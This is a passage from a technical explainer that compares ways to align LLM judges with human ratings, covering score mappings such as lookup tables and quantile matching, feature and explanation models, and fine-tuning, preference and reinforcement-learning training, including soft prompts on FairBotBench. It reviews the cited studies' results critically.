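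$$\sum_z P(z) \max_y P(y \mid z)$$

where $P(z)$ is how often the judge uses label $z$, and $P(y \mid z)$ is how often people say $y$ when the judge says $z$. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56. The lookup table reaches the limit only if the labelled sample identifies the commonest human label correctly in every row, which a small sample may fail to do.

The example also shows a drawback. People called 22 of the replies good, but the corrected judge never uses that label. The table maximises exact matches, even when that means dropping a whole category. A company that wanted to find its best replies would be better off with the uncorrected judge.

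When there are only two labels, the lookup table rarely changes anything, because it replaces a label only if the judge is wrong more than half the time it uses that label. On LLMBar, where the judge chooses the better of two answers to an instruction, all three models tested had the same accuracy before and after correction (85.1%, 77.2% and 86.5%). A user who wants a better judge of pairs is therefore unlikely to benefit from this method unless the judge also reports ties or degrees of preference.

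### The 142% average gain

Van den Burg and colleagues tested the method on 29 tasks from ten datasets, with Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, all models from late 2023 or early 2024. They fitted each mapping on 100 items, or on 25% of the data when a dataset had fewer than 400. Correction improved agreement on 79% of the tasks for Claude, 83% for Mixtral and 72% for Llama. Agreement increased by an average of 142% across the three models (117% for Claude, 143% for Mixtral and 167% for Llama).

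These are averages of relative gains, so a task where the judge started near zero can outweigh all the others. Two such tasks account for most of Claude's figure.

| Claude 3 Sonnet | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of summaries (SummEval) | 4.5% | 79.7% | 75.2 | 1,672% |
| Type of medical response | 5.6% | 79.9% | 74.3 | 1,320% |
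| Average of the other 27 tasks | 55.6% | 61.2% | 5.6 | 14% |
| Average of all 29 tasks | 52.1% | 62.5% | 10.4 | 117% |

The two tasks contribute about 103 of the 116.5 percentage points in Claude's average relative gain. The median gain across the 29 tasks was about 5 points of accuracy, which is the better guide to what a user should expect. A low starting point also inflates relative gains. Llama ended at 80.2% on the fluency of summaries, about the same as Claude, but its relative gain was 3,009% because it started at 2.6%.

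A typical gain of 5 points from 100 labelled items is still useful, especially as it requires no new calls to the judge. With only 20 labelled items, Claude's median gain fell to about 2 points, and its accuracy dropped on 8 of the 29 tasks, compared with 4 tasks when there were 100 items.

### Falling back on the commonest label

On several tasks, three judges with quite different accuracies ended up almost level after correction.

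| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of summaries | 4.5% → 79.7% | 3.3% → 79.7% | 2.6% → 80.2% |
| Seriousness of medical questions | 39.7% → 85.0% | 43.2% → 85.3% | 21.1% → 85.2% |
| Contradictions in reasoning (CosmosQA) | 68.6% → 78.0% | 57.2% → 77.9% | 61.6% → 78.0% |
| Type of medical response | 5.6% → 79.9% | 11.0% → 68.1% | 5.6% → 75.1% |

The most likely explanation for the first three rows is that the lookup table gave nearly every item the same label. This happens when one human label is so common that it is the most frequent in every row of the lookup table, regardless of the judge's output. Van den Burg and colleagues don't report how often each human label occurred, so this is an inference, but other descriptions of the data support it.

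The medical questions come from *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* by Abercrombie and Rieser (2022). They took questions from a medical forum on Reddit, collected responses from Amazon's Alexa, a research chatbot and Reddit users, and had a nurse label both. In their test samples, the nurse marked about 87% of the medical questions as non-serious. A program that called every medical question non-serious would therefore have scored about as well as the three corrected judges, while missing every emergency.

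*ReFeR* (2024) reports that more than 1,100 of SummEval's 1,600 summaries (at least 69%) have the top fluency score of 5. That is below 80%, but the two figures may not be comparable. If the count uses the average of several raters, a summary gets a 5 only when every rater gives it a 5, so more than 69% of the individual ratings would be 5s.

If the inference is right, the corrected judges on these tasks have a kappa close to zero, like the judge in Zhang and Coston's study that called every response faithful. Anyone who uses a lookup table should compare its accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

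The medical response types are different, since no single type accounted for much more than half of the nurse's labels. A judge that ignored the responses could not have reached 68% to 80% accuracy after correction, so the judges must have been able to tell the types apart to some extent but given them the wrong names. Before correction, every judge was right less often than random guessing among the six types would have been (about 17%), which also suggests a systematic mix-up that the lookup table was able to correct.

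Van den Burg and colleagues explain this result by saying that the models tended to answer "non-serious" where the nurse had chosen "not medical", and that the mapping learned to replace the first with the second. This explanation is puzzling, because "non-serious" belongs to the scale for the seriousness of questions and is not among the options in the prompt they print for this task. The example still shows how the lookup table works, but the exact cause of the mix-up is unclear.

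Missing capitals may explain the very low fluency scores. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the same summaries. Their agreement with experts on fluency was below chance, with Krippendorff's alphas of −0.419 and −0.106. The researchers suspect that their rubric contributed, because it asked for text without formatting problems and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. If the older judges also took off points for missing capitals, a sentence in the prompt might have prevented the problem.

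The same study suggests a judge's score can leave out information that the model has. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the judges' internal states, and reached agreement of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. Refitting the score alone improved agreement but didn't match the probes. A user with black-box access cannot read the internal states, so a score mapping can use only the information in the printed score.

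### Comparisons with demonstrations and with people

Van den Burg and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations to the prompt, one for each label. Without a mapping, these raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for Claude and 1.1 for Mixtral, and lowered it by 1.4 for Llama. Claude's gain came from a single task, judging the fluency of summaries, where accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Without that task, its average would have fallen slightly.

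This result shows that the mapping beats a basic prompt, but it doesn't show whether it would beat a carefully tuned one. The researchers took their prompts from an existing benchmark and didn't try to improve them. They regard prompt tuning as something to combine with their method, and a user can do both.

A mapping fitted on one task can help on a similar one. The researchers fitted a mapping on ratings of the coherence of GPT-3's reasoning on one set of questions, then applied it to coherence ratings for three other sets. Claude's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 76.6%, from 84.7% to 86.2% and from 59.7% to 65.1%, about as much as with mappings fitted on those tasks. For Mixtral, the transferred mapping also beat the uncorrected judge, but it was 9 to 11 points worse than a mapping fitted on the task itself. All these tasks used the same criterion and the same kind of text, so the test doesn't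 show that a mapping for coherence would work for another criterion, such as politeness.

The paper reports that corrected judges exceeded inter-human agreement on four of the six tasks with several raters. Correction alone does not account for this, because Claude already exceeded this level on four of the six tasks without correction, and Llama on five. Correction made the biggest difference for Mixtral, which went from one task to four.

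Using agreement between human raters as the benchmark also favours the corrected judge, because it has learned from 100 examples how these raters use the scale, while each human rater applies a personal standard and has never seen the others' labels. If one rater is always a point stricter than another, their scores never match exactly, but correcting one rater's scores with a lookup table would make the two agree almost perfectly.

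Even a judge that ignores the items can beat people on this measure. Suppose two raters each score 60% of items as 4, 20% as 3 and 20% as 5, with no relation between their choices. They agree on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of items, while a judge that always answers 4 agrees with each of them on 60%. Real raters are not this inconsistent, but people agreed with each other on only 21% to 45% of items across the six tasks, so always giving a common label could do well. A fair comparison would fit the same kind of mapping to a human rater's labels and test both mappings on new items.

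### Matching the spread of scores

A lookup table treats scores as unrelated categories. If people give 2, 3 and 4 almost equally often to items that the judge scores 4, a single extra vote can make the table convert 4 to 2, even though 3 would be safer. The table can also reverse the order of two scores, for instance by converting 3 to 4 and 4 to 2.

Quantile matching avoids this by using the order of the scores. Educational testers have long used it to compare results from different exams: a mark that puts a student in the top 10% on one exam counts as equal to the mark that does so on another. Subasic and colleagues apply the idea to LLM judges:

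$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}(F_J(j))$$

$F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's scores that are $j$ or lower. $F_H^{-1}$ maps that share to the human score at the same position in the human distribution. Suppose that, in a labelled sample, 10% of human scores are 1, 20% are 2, 30% are 3, 25% are 4 and 15% are 5, and that the judge's scores tend to be higher.

| Judge's score | Share of judge's scores | Share at or below this score | Human score at that position |
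|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | 2 |
| 4 | 35% | 50% | 3 |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 5 |

A judge's 4 becomes a 3, because half of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and the median human score is 3. But a 5 stays a 5, even though only 15% of human scores are that high. As written, the formula always converts the judge's highest score to the highest human score, so it can do little to correct a judge that gives almost everything full marks.

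Using the judge's probabilities for each score can help separate tied answers. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 4, the method can convert each score separately and average the results, weighted by probability. With the conversions in the table, that answer would get 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, while an answer with a probability of 1 for a 5 would still get a 5.

Unlike the lookup table, quantile matching compares only the overall distributions of judge and human scores, and ignores which scores belong to the same item. If a judge gave scores at random, a lookup table would give one label to almost everything. Quantile matching would instead spread the scores out the way human scores are spread, but they would still be random. The histogram of corrected scores therefore can't be used to tell whether the judge is any good.

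### A comparison of 17 corrections

Subasic and colleagues tested quantile matching against other corrections on 62,621 judgments from five datasets that use five-point scales. Their main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. They set aside 30% of the items for testing and fitted the corrections on the rest. The table shows medians for some of the methods, and its figures for the uncorrected judge are calculated from the percentage improvements they report.

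| Method | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching with the judge's uncertainty | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Average of the labelled items with the nearest judge scores | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

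Quantile matching reduced the error by about 31% and came closest to the human spread of scores. Isotonic regression matched more human scores exactly, but it moved the spread further from the human one than it was before correction. This method finds the best-fitting rule that never lowers a corrected score as the judge's score rises. The change in spread is consistent with how the method works, since it predicts the average human score for each judge score, and averages rarely reach the ends of the scale.

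Which of the simpler methods is used matters less than whether the scores are corrected at all. Fourteen of the 17 methods reduced the error significantly, and many ended within a few hundredths of a point of one another. The lead of quantile matching may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers tested some methods, including their own, repeatedly as labels came in, and the figures appear to use the best result each of these achieved on the test items, while methods fitted only once had a single result.

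None of these corrections fixed ranking errors. The median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494. This was expected for methods that cannot reverse the order of two scores, but the median was also unchanged for methods that could.

A small labelled sample was usually enough to correct the scores. For methods fitted once on the whole sample, using all the available labels instead of 10% of them lowered the error by only 4.3%. On SummEval, quantile matching came within 5% of the average error of these methods with about 1% of the available labels, which would be around a dozen summaries. Across datasets, methods that learned from one label or batch at a time typically needed a quarter to a third of the labels to get that close.

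Stopping after 100 or 200 labelled items worked better than using programs to detect when the error had levelled off. The error was typically about 2% higher with 100 labels than with all of them, and with 200 there was almost no difference.

Other studies report results that are less favourable or depend more on conditions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found rescaling unreliable with fewer than roughly 40 labelled items, and *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) preferred a linear correction with 100 labels but a neural network with 1,500. The choice of items may also matter, so *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides a fixed set of 32.

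### Smaller judges and mixed tasks

Correction might also save money by making a small judge as good as a large one. On average across all the methods, it closed 84% of the gap in mean absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023 points. It closed 70% of the gap for Qwen3-30B and about 35% to 45% for three much smaller models. A fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, fell further behind, possibly because up to 20% of its replies were unusable.

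However, two judges can have similar errors after correction even when one orders the items much worse, because correction can pull both towards the most common human scores. In van den Burg and colleagues' results, Mixtral matched Claude after correction on tasks where one label seems to dominate, but reached only 29.9% against Claude's 38.3% on the informativeness of news summaries, and 58.9% against 81.1% on spotting missing steps in solutions to maths problems. Before replacing a large judge with a small one, a user should therefore compare their rank correlations as well as their errors.

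All the methods did badly on BiGGen Bench, which covers nine abilities, including planning and tool use, and has a separate rubric for each question. A single mapping corrects every 4 in the same way, whatever ability the question tests. If the judge is a point too generous on planning questions and a point too strict on tool use, the two errors cancel in the average, and the mapping changes nothing. Subasic and colleagues conclude that users should fit a separate mapping for each criterion, which takes little computation but requires labels for each criterion.

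"Badly" means that no method reached the target error on BiGGen Bench. That target appears to be an average over all five datasets, so a method could miss it on a hard dataset and still improve on the uncorrected judge. Another study found improvements on BiGGen Bench.

### Adding features of the text

A correction that uses only the judge's score must treat all answers with the same score alike. If the judge undervalues long answers, a correction can bring some of their scores in line with human ones, but only if it also uses each answer's length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bridge, a statistical model based on this idea and designed for any judge, including one available only as a black box.

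Bridge assumes that each answer has a hidden quality score, $Z^h$, that drives people's ratings. A set of cutoffs $\alpha$ divides the range of hidden scores into ratings, numbered from 0 to $K$:

$$P(\text{human rating} \le k) = \sigma(\alpha_{k+1} - Z^h) \quad \text{for } k < K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An answer well above a cutoff will probably get a higher rating, and one near the cutoff could go either way. The judge has its own cutoffs and its own hidden score, which depends on the human one and on features of the text, $X$, such as length or the use of bold type:

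$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

A positive value in $\gamma$ means the judge rewards a feature more than people do, and a negative value means it rewards the feature less.

To fit the model, a program first finds the probability that the judge would give each rating, either from token probabilities or by asking for the rating 50 times. It converts these probabilities into hidden scores for the judge. It then uses the human labels to estimate $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the human cutoffs. Solving the equation for $Z^h$ gives the corrected score:

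$$Z^h = \frac{Z^l - \gamma^\top X}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ for length is −0.5, with length measured so that an average answer scores 0. The judge gives a hidden score of 1.2 to a short answer (length −1) and 0.9 to a long one (length +1). The corrected scores are 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 for the short answer and 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for the long one. The long answer now ranks first, a change that a correction using only the scores could not have made.

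Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Prometheus 2, on BiGGen Bench and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two models' answers. With 20 to 320 human labels, even the version without any features was more accurate than the uncorrected judges and gave more realistic probabilities. It did at least as well as ordinary logistic regression, and clearly better on BiGGen Bench, even though it had not been fitted on any of the test questions there.

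The features were more useful for diagnosis than for correction. After controlling for other features, people on both datasets gave more weight to length than any of the six judges did. This contradicts the common belief that LLM judges favour long answers too much, which has led some evaluations to penalise length. People on Chatbot Arena also gave more weight to creativity, while the judges gave more weight to bold text. The differences were not significant on technical questions, though there were fewer of these. Adding features could improve predictions, but the version without them had already produced the largest gains.

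That is a little disappointing for anyone hoping to repair ranking errors this way. Perhaps 320 labels are too few to estimate many features well, or the features a program can measure easily are not the ones people care about. Bridge also costs more than a simple mapping when the judge doesn't return token probabilities, because users must pay for repeated replies to every item.

### Adding the judge's written explanation

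Many judges explain their verdicts before giving a score, and the explanation may contain information missing from the score. A judge might write that a summary "omits the main finding" and still give it a 4. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) have the judge write its evaluation but use a small statistical model to assign the score.

Their simplest model predicts the human score $s$ from an embedding of the explanation, $\phi(e)$, together with the judge's own score, $b$:

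$$\hat{s} = \theta_e^\top \phi(e) + \theta_b\, b + c$$

The weights $\theta_e$ and $\theta_b$ and the constant $c$ come from ridge regression on human scores. If $\theta_e$ and $c$ are zero and $\theta_b$ is 1, the model outputs the judge's original score, so it can in principle default to that score when the explanations don't help. A second model predicts the probability of each possible score. Two more models handle comparisons. One uses the judge's explanation of which answer is better, and the other uses the difference between the explanations the judge gives when it evaluates each answer separately.

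The researchers took the embeddings from the judge's final layer, which requires access to the judge's internals. Embeddings from a different model gave similar results for ratings and slightly worse results for comparisons, so the method can also work without that access.

They tested it on human ratings of summaries and on HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers to instructions, using 10% of the available training data. The table shows the results for Prometheus, a specialist judge. Squared error penalises large mistakes more heavily than absolute error does.

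| Method | Summaries: squared error | Summaries: rank correlation | HelpSteer2: squared error | HelpSteer2: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus alone | 6.35 | 0.315 | 2.23 | 0.152 |
| Corrected from score and explanation | 2.63 | 0.292 | 1.43 | 0.244 |
| Always predicting the average human score | 2.87 | none | 1.56 | none |
| Fine-tuned Prometheus | 3.62 | 0.330 | 2.13 | 0.300 |

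Correction reduced the squared error on summaries by more than half, but giving every summary the average human score would have achieved over 90% of that reduction. On HelpSteer2, the same approach would have achieved about 84% of the reduction. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the typical human score, as with the lookup tables that seem to fall back on one label.

The rank correlations are more informative, because predicting the average cannot improve them. Correction raised the correlation for HelpSteer2 and lowered it for summaries, and the same happened with a second judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Reading the explanation can therefore improve or worsen the order of the items. Fine-tuning Prometheus produced a better order on both datasets, but it took 14 minutes of computing on the summaries, while the correction took less than one minute.

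The method's best results come from comparing two answers. On a dataset that pairs good answers with fluent but flawed ones, the model that used separate evaluations raised accuracy from 64.8% to 78.3% with Prometheus and from 61.5% to 80.0% with Llama, where it also beat fine-tuning. On a second dataset, it made almost no difference with Prometheus and lowered Llama's accuracy from 71.0% to 63.5%. Neither dataset contains human preferences. GPT-4 and Claude 3 helped to write the flawed answers in the first, and GPT-4 ranked the answers in the second. The results show that a judge's explanations can contain information missing from its verdicts, but these experiments did not test whether that information helps predict which of two answers people prefer.

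## The case for training the judge

Supporters of training argue that people often apply standards they cannot fully explain. An experienced editor may see at once that a summary is poor, yet be unable to write a rule that would lead someone else to the same verdict. Training adjusts the judge until its verdicts match a large number of human ones, so nobody has to spell out the standard. Google Cloud recommends tuning when customers have "complex intuitions about a task" that they struggle to express in a prompt.

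A small trained judge also costs little to run. If it runs on the owner's own computers, confidential texts stay there, and no vendor can change or retire it.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares training a judge with a method called reweighting. In reweighting, an untrained judge compares two responses on 87 named attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and a regression learns from labelled pairs how much each attribute should count. The data were 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets, each with a label for the better response. Some labels came from people and others from AI models or benchmark criteria. Both methods learned from three quarters of the pairs, and the table shows their accuracy on the rest.

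| Judge | Untrained | Reweighted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 63.8% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 66.7% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 70.8% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

The three Qwen judges did better after fine-tuning than after reweighting, so the labels seem to contain information that a weighted list of 87 attributes misses. That information may still be possible to put into words, because this kind of regression cannot express even a simple exception, such as penalizing extra detail when the question asked for one word. The advantage of fine-tuning was also modest, and Llama 4 Scout did better after reweighting.

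The results support small judges more clearly. After training, the model with 4 billion weights beat the untrained model with 27 billion.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the judge receives an item with its instructions, $x$, and learns to produce the human label, $y$. A program adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

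Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired reply, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose people gave a summary a 4 and the judge assigns that score a probability of 0.2. The loss is then −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36.

This loss ignores the order of the scores, so it is 1.61 whether the judge puts the remaining probability on a 3 or on a 1. *DramaChain Bench* (2026), which includes trained judges for AI-generated short dramas, therefore adds a distance-based objective that pulls the judge's probability-weighted average score towards the mean human score.

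A judge that explains its verdicts needs explanations to learn from, but human raters often leave only a label. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, in which a teacher model judges every item and explains its verdict, and the researchers keep only the replies whose verdict matches the label. The judge then learns its reasoning from the teacher's remaining explanations.

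LoRA, the cheaper form of fine-tuning, freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The owner can store these small matrices separately, with one set for each rating task.

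### Preference optimisation

Filtering discards every reply in which the teacher model reached the wrong verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses those replies as well. For each item it takes a reply with the right verdict, $y^+$, and one with the wrong verdict, $y^-$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

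Here, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the judge assigns to a reply during training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the right reply gains probability relative to the wrong one. $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the judge to its original behaviour.

The "preference" in DPO is between two verdicts on the same item, whereas a human preference label usually compares two answers. Someone with 1,000 human choices between answers therefore has to turn each one into a right and a wrong verdict before training the judge with DPO.

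### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the judge doesn't imitate example replies. It writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a program rewards it when the verdict matches the label. Researchers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the judge writes several replies to the same item and the program compares each reply's reward, $r_i$, with the average for the group:

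$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of reply $i$ under the updated judge divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to change a reply's probability by more than a small fraction in one step. The last term penalises the judge for moving far from the original model.

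*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train judges that score two answers from 1 to 10. A reply earns 1 point for the correct format. It earns 2 more for ranking the answers correctly, or loses 1.5 for ranking them incorrectly. Scores that match the label exactly earn another 1 point. If the ranking is correct and the two scores are off by no more than 2 in total, the reply earns 0.6 instead. A reply with the correct ranking also earns 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the gap in the label.

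Suppose the label gives the two answers 8 and 5, and the judge writes four replies.

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Gap | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.86 |
| 7 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.53 |
| 9 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 5 and 7 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.70 |

Most of the reward depends on choosing the right winner, so training strongly discourages the last reply and treats the other three fairly similarly.

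Chen and colleagues trained the same models with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, then tested them on about 1,000 comparisons labelled by humans. The 7B model's agreement with the human labels was 64.0% before training, 73.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.3% after reinforcement learning. The 3B model's was 68.5%, 70.6% and 77.7%. These are large gains, even though the training labels came from GPT-4. The researchers argue that supervised fine-tuning helps least where judging takes reasoning, but their evidence is a trend across only five categories of question.

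*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward to reduce position bias. Its judge evaluates every pair in both orders and gets a consistency reward only if it picks the right answer both times. The judges in *RM-R1* (2025) write a rubric for the question before they evaluate the answers, according to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026).

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can choose the right answer for a bad reason. Two projects from autumn 2026 try to correct this with more human input. *EnGRICH* (2026) starts from a small set of comparisons with written human critiques and a larger set with only preference labels. It learns from the critiques which points a sound evaluation should cover, and uses those points to supervise the judge's reasoning on the larger set. *DramaChain Bench* gives part of the reward for locating the same defects that human raters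 marked. It also trains on mean human scores, unlike JudgeLRM and J1.

Reinforcement learning takes much more processor time than supervised fine-tuning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one pass through the supervised training data took about 10 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 80 processor-hours. With GRPO, 100 training steps took about 20 hours on 32 processors, or 640 processor-hours, and the best judges needed 100 to 200 steps.

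### Training through a vendor

Customers who lack the hardware can pay a vendor to do the training. Google Cloud's *Configure a judge model* documents a function for tuning a Gemini model as a judge. The customer chooses a base model and supplies one file of training examples and another for validation. The function returns a judge configuration that points to the tuned model and works like any other. The judge runs four times per item by default, and can run up to 32 times, to average out random variation.

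Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* suggests starting with 100 examples and adding thousands more if necessary. A judge may need thousands. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on 256 labels from each of their 17 datasets, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.9 points. A single narrow task may need fewer labels than such a mixture.

Google's preference tuning makes preferred responses more likely and dispreferred ones less likely, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. A customer who wants to train a judge therefore has to upload pairs of verdicts, because uploading pairs of chatbot answers will produce a model that writes better answers.

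The vendor keeps the tuned weights, so the customer cannot move the judge elsewhere. The customer also cannot see some of the tuning process. Google Cloud stores the training data and tuned model in a region the customer selects, but may run the computation elsewhere in the US or EU without the customer noticing. OpenAI's interface lets customers start, pause and cancel a job and follow its progress.

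The choice of base models can be narrow. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user points out that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

There is little public evidence about how well vendor-tuned judges agree with people. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, originally used judges trained through OpenAI's service from a model called Curie. These well-known judges no longer exist because OpenAI withdrew Curie. According to the model page *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, other researchers trained replacements on Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers comparing new results with old ones now have to allow for the change of judge.

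### Soft prompts and the FairBotBench study

Soft prompt tuning leaves all the model's weights unchanged. A language model converts each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. In soft prompt tuning, a program places a few extra vectors, $P$, in front of the others and adjusts only those:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_t \log p_{\theta,P}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, but the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The learned vectors need not correspond to any words, so people cannot read them as they can read a rubric. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so 32 vectors contain 131,072 numbers, about one for every 60,000 weights in the model. The method requires a model that accepts vectors as well as text, so it cannot be used with an ordinary hosted judge.

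*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, November 2026) tested soft prompts on FairBotBench, a collection of conversations between customers and online shops' chatbots. Three people had rated every chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, with 5 as the best score on each. The researchers trained on 9,615 replies and tested on 1,941, using the rounded average of the three ratings as the label.

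They used four models (Qwen 3.5 in 0.8B and 9B versions, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) and trained a separate set of 32 vectors for each combination of model and quality. They placed the vectors before a short rubric defining the five scores. In all 12 combinations, the trained judge agreed with people more closely than the same model did with the rubric alone.

Some of the gains were large. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. A judge that always gave the most common score could not have reached the alphas seen after training. Across the 12 combinations, mean absolute error ranged from 0.89 to 2.64 points before training and from 0.35 to 0.82 afterwards.

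The trained Qwen 3.5 9B also beat two judges hosted by OpenAI, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. Llama 3.1 8B clearly beat both on personalisation. Even Qwen 3.5 0.8B beat both on personalisation and beat GPT-5.4 mini on bias, while Llama 3.2 1B scored below both.

The researchers also tested random, untrained vectors to see whether any extra vectors would have the same effect. These sometimes improved the worst judges, perhaps by disrupting their tendency to give nearly everything the same score. The trained vectors did better in every case except Llama 3.2 1B on bias, where one way of starting the training gave unstable results.

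They also removed the rubric, leaving the vectors as the judge's only instructions. Qwen 3.5 9B did slightly better on all three qualities, though the researchers read its scores differently in this test, forcing a choice among the five digits. Llama 3.1 8B did worse, falling from 0.752 to 0.583 on toxicity. For some models, then, 32 vectors are enough to specify the whole rating task.

### Whether training or better instructions made the difference

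Much of the large gain on toxicity comes from a poor starting point. Under the short rubric, the judge must "assess the toxicity" of a reply on a scale of 1 to 5, but a polite reply should get a 5. A model could easily give high scores to toxic replies instead, and Llama 3.1 8B seems to have partly done so. Its alpha was −0.539, and reversing its scores alone raised it to 0.391.

The human annotators had received a longer guideline, which states that 1 is worst and 5 is best and asks whether the language is polite. When Janusko and colleagues gave this guideline to the untrained models, agreement on toxicity rose for all four.

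| Toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Short rubric | −0.398 | −0.539 |
| Full guideline, no training | 0.757 | 0.644 |

For Llama, the guideline accounts for over 90% of the improvement in alpha from −0.539 to the trained judge's 0.752. The trained Qwen judge also beat the guideline prompt, but by at most 0.243, because alpha cannot exceed 1. The guideline alone had raised Qwen's alpha by 1.155.

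The case for training is stronger for the other two qualities, bias and personalisation. The guideline helped some models and hurt others on these, while the trained judges did better than either prompt. Annotators' bias scores clustered around 3, which the short rubric defines as "mild bias", even though the conversations were ordinary shopping ones. A model could learn that habit from examples, but could hardly infer it from the written definitions.

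The comparison with the hosted judges is less convincing. Both received only the short rubric and no labels, so the unclear instructions that limited the untrained models may have limited them too. A fairer test would have given them the full guideline and used some of the 9,615 labels to fit a score mapping. Neither was OpenAI's strongest model. The study shows that a small trained judge can beat a hosted one given only the short rubric, which matters to anyone with many labels and a tight budget, but it doesn't show which would do better if both had the full guideline.

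For each trained judge, the researchers also reported whichever of two versions scored better on the test set, which slightly inflates the results. This probably matters least for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the training.

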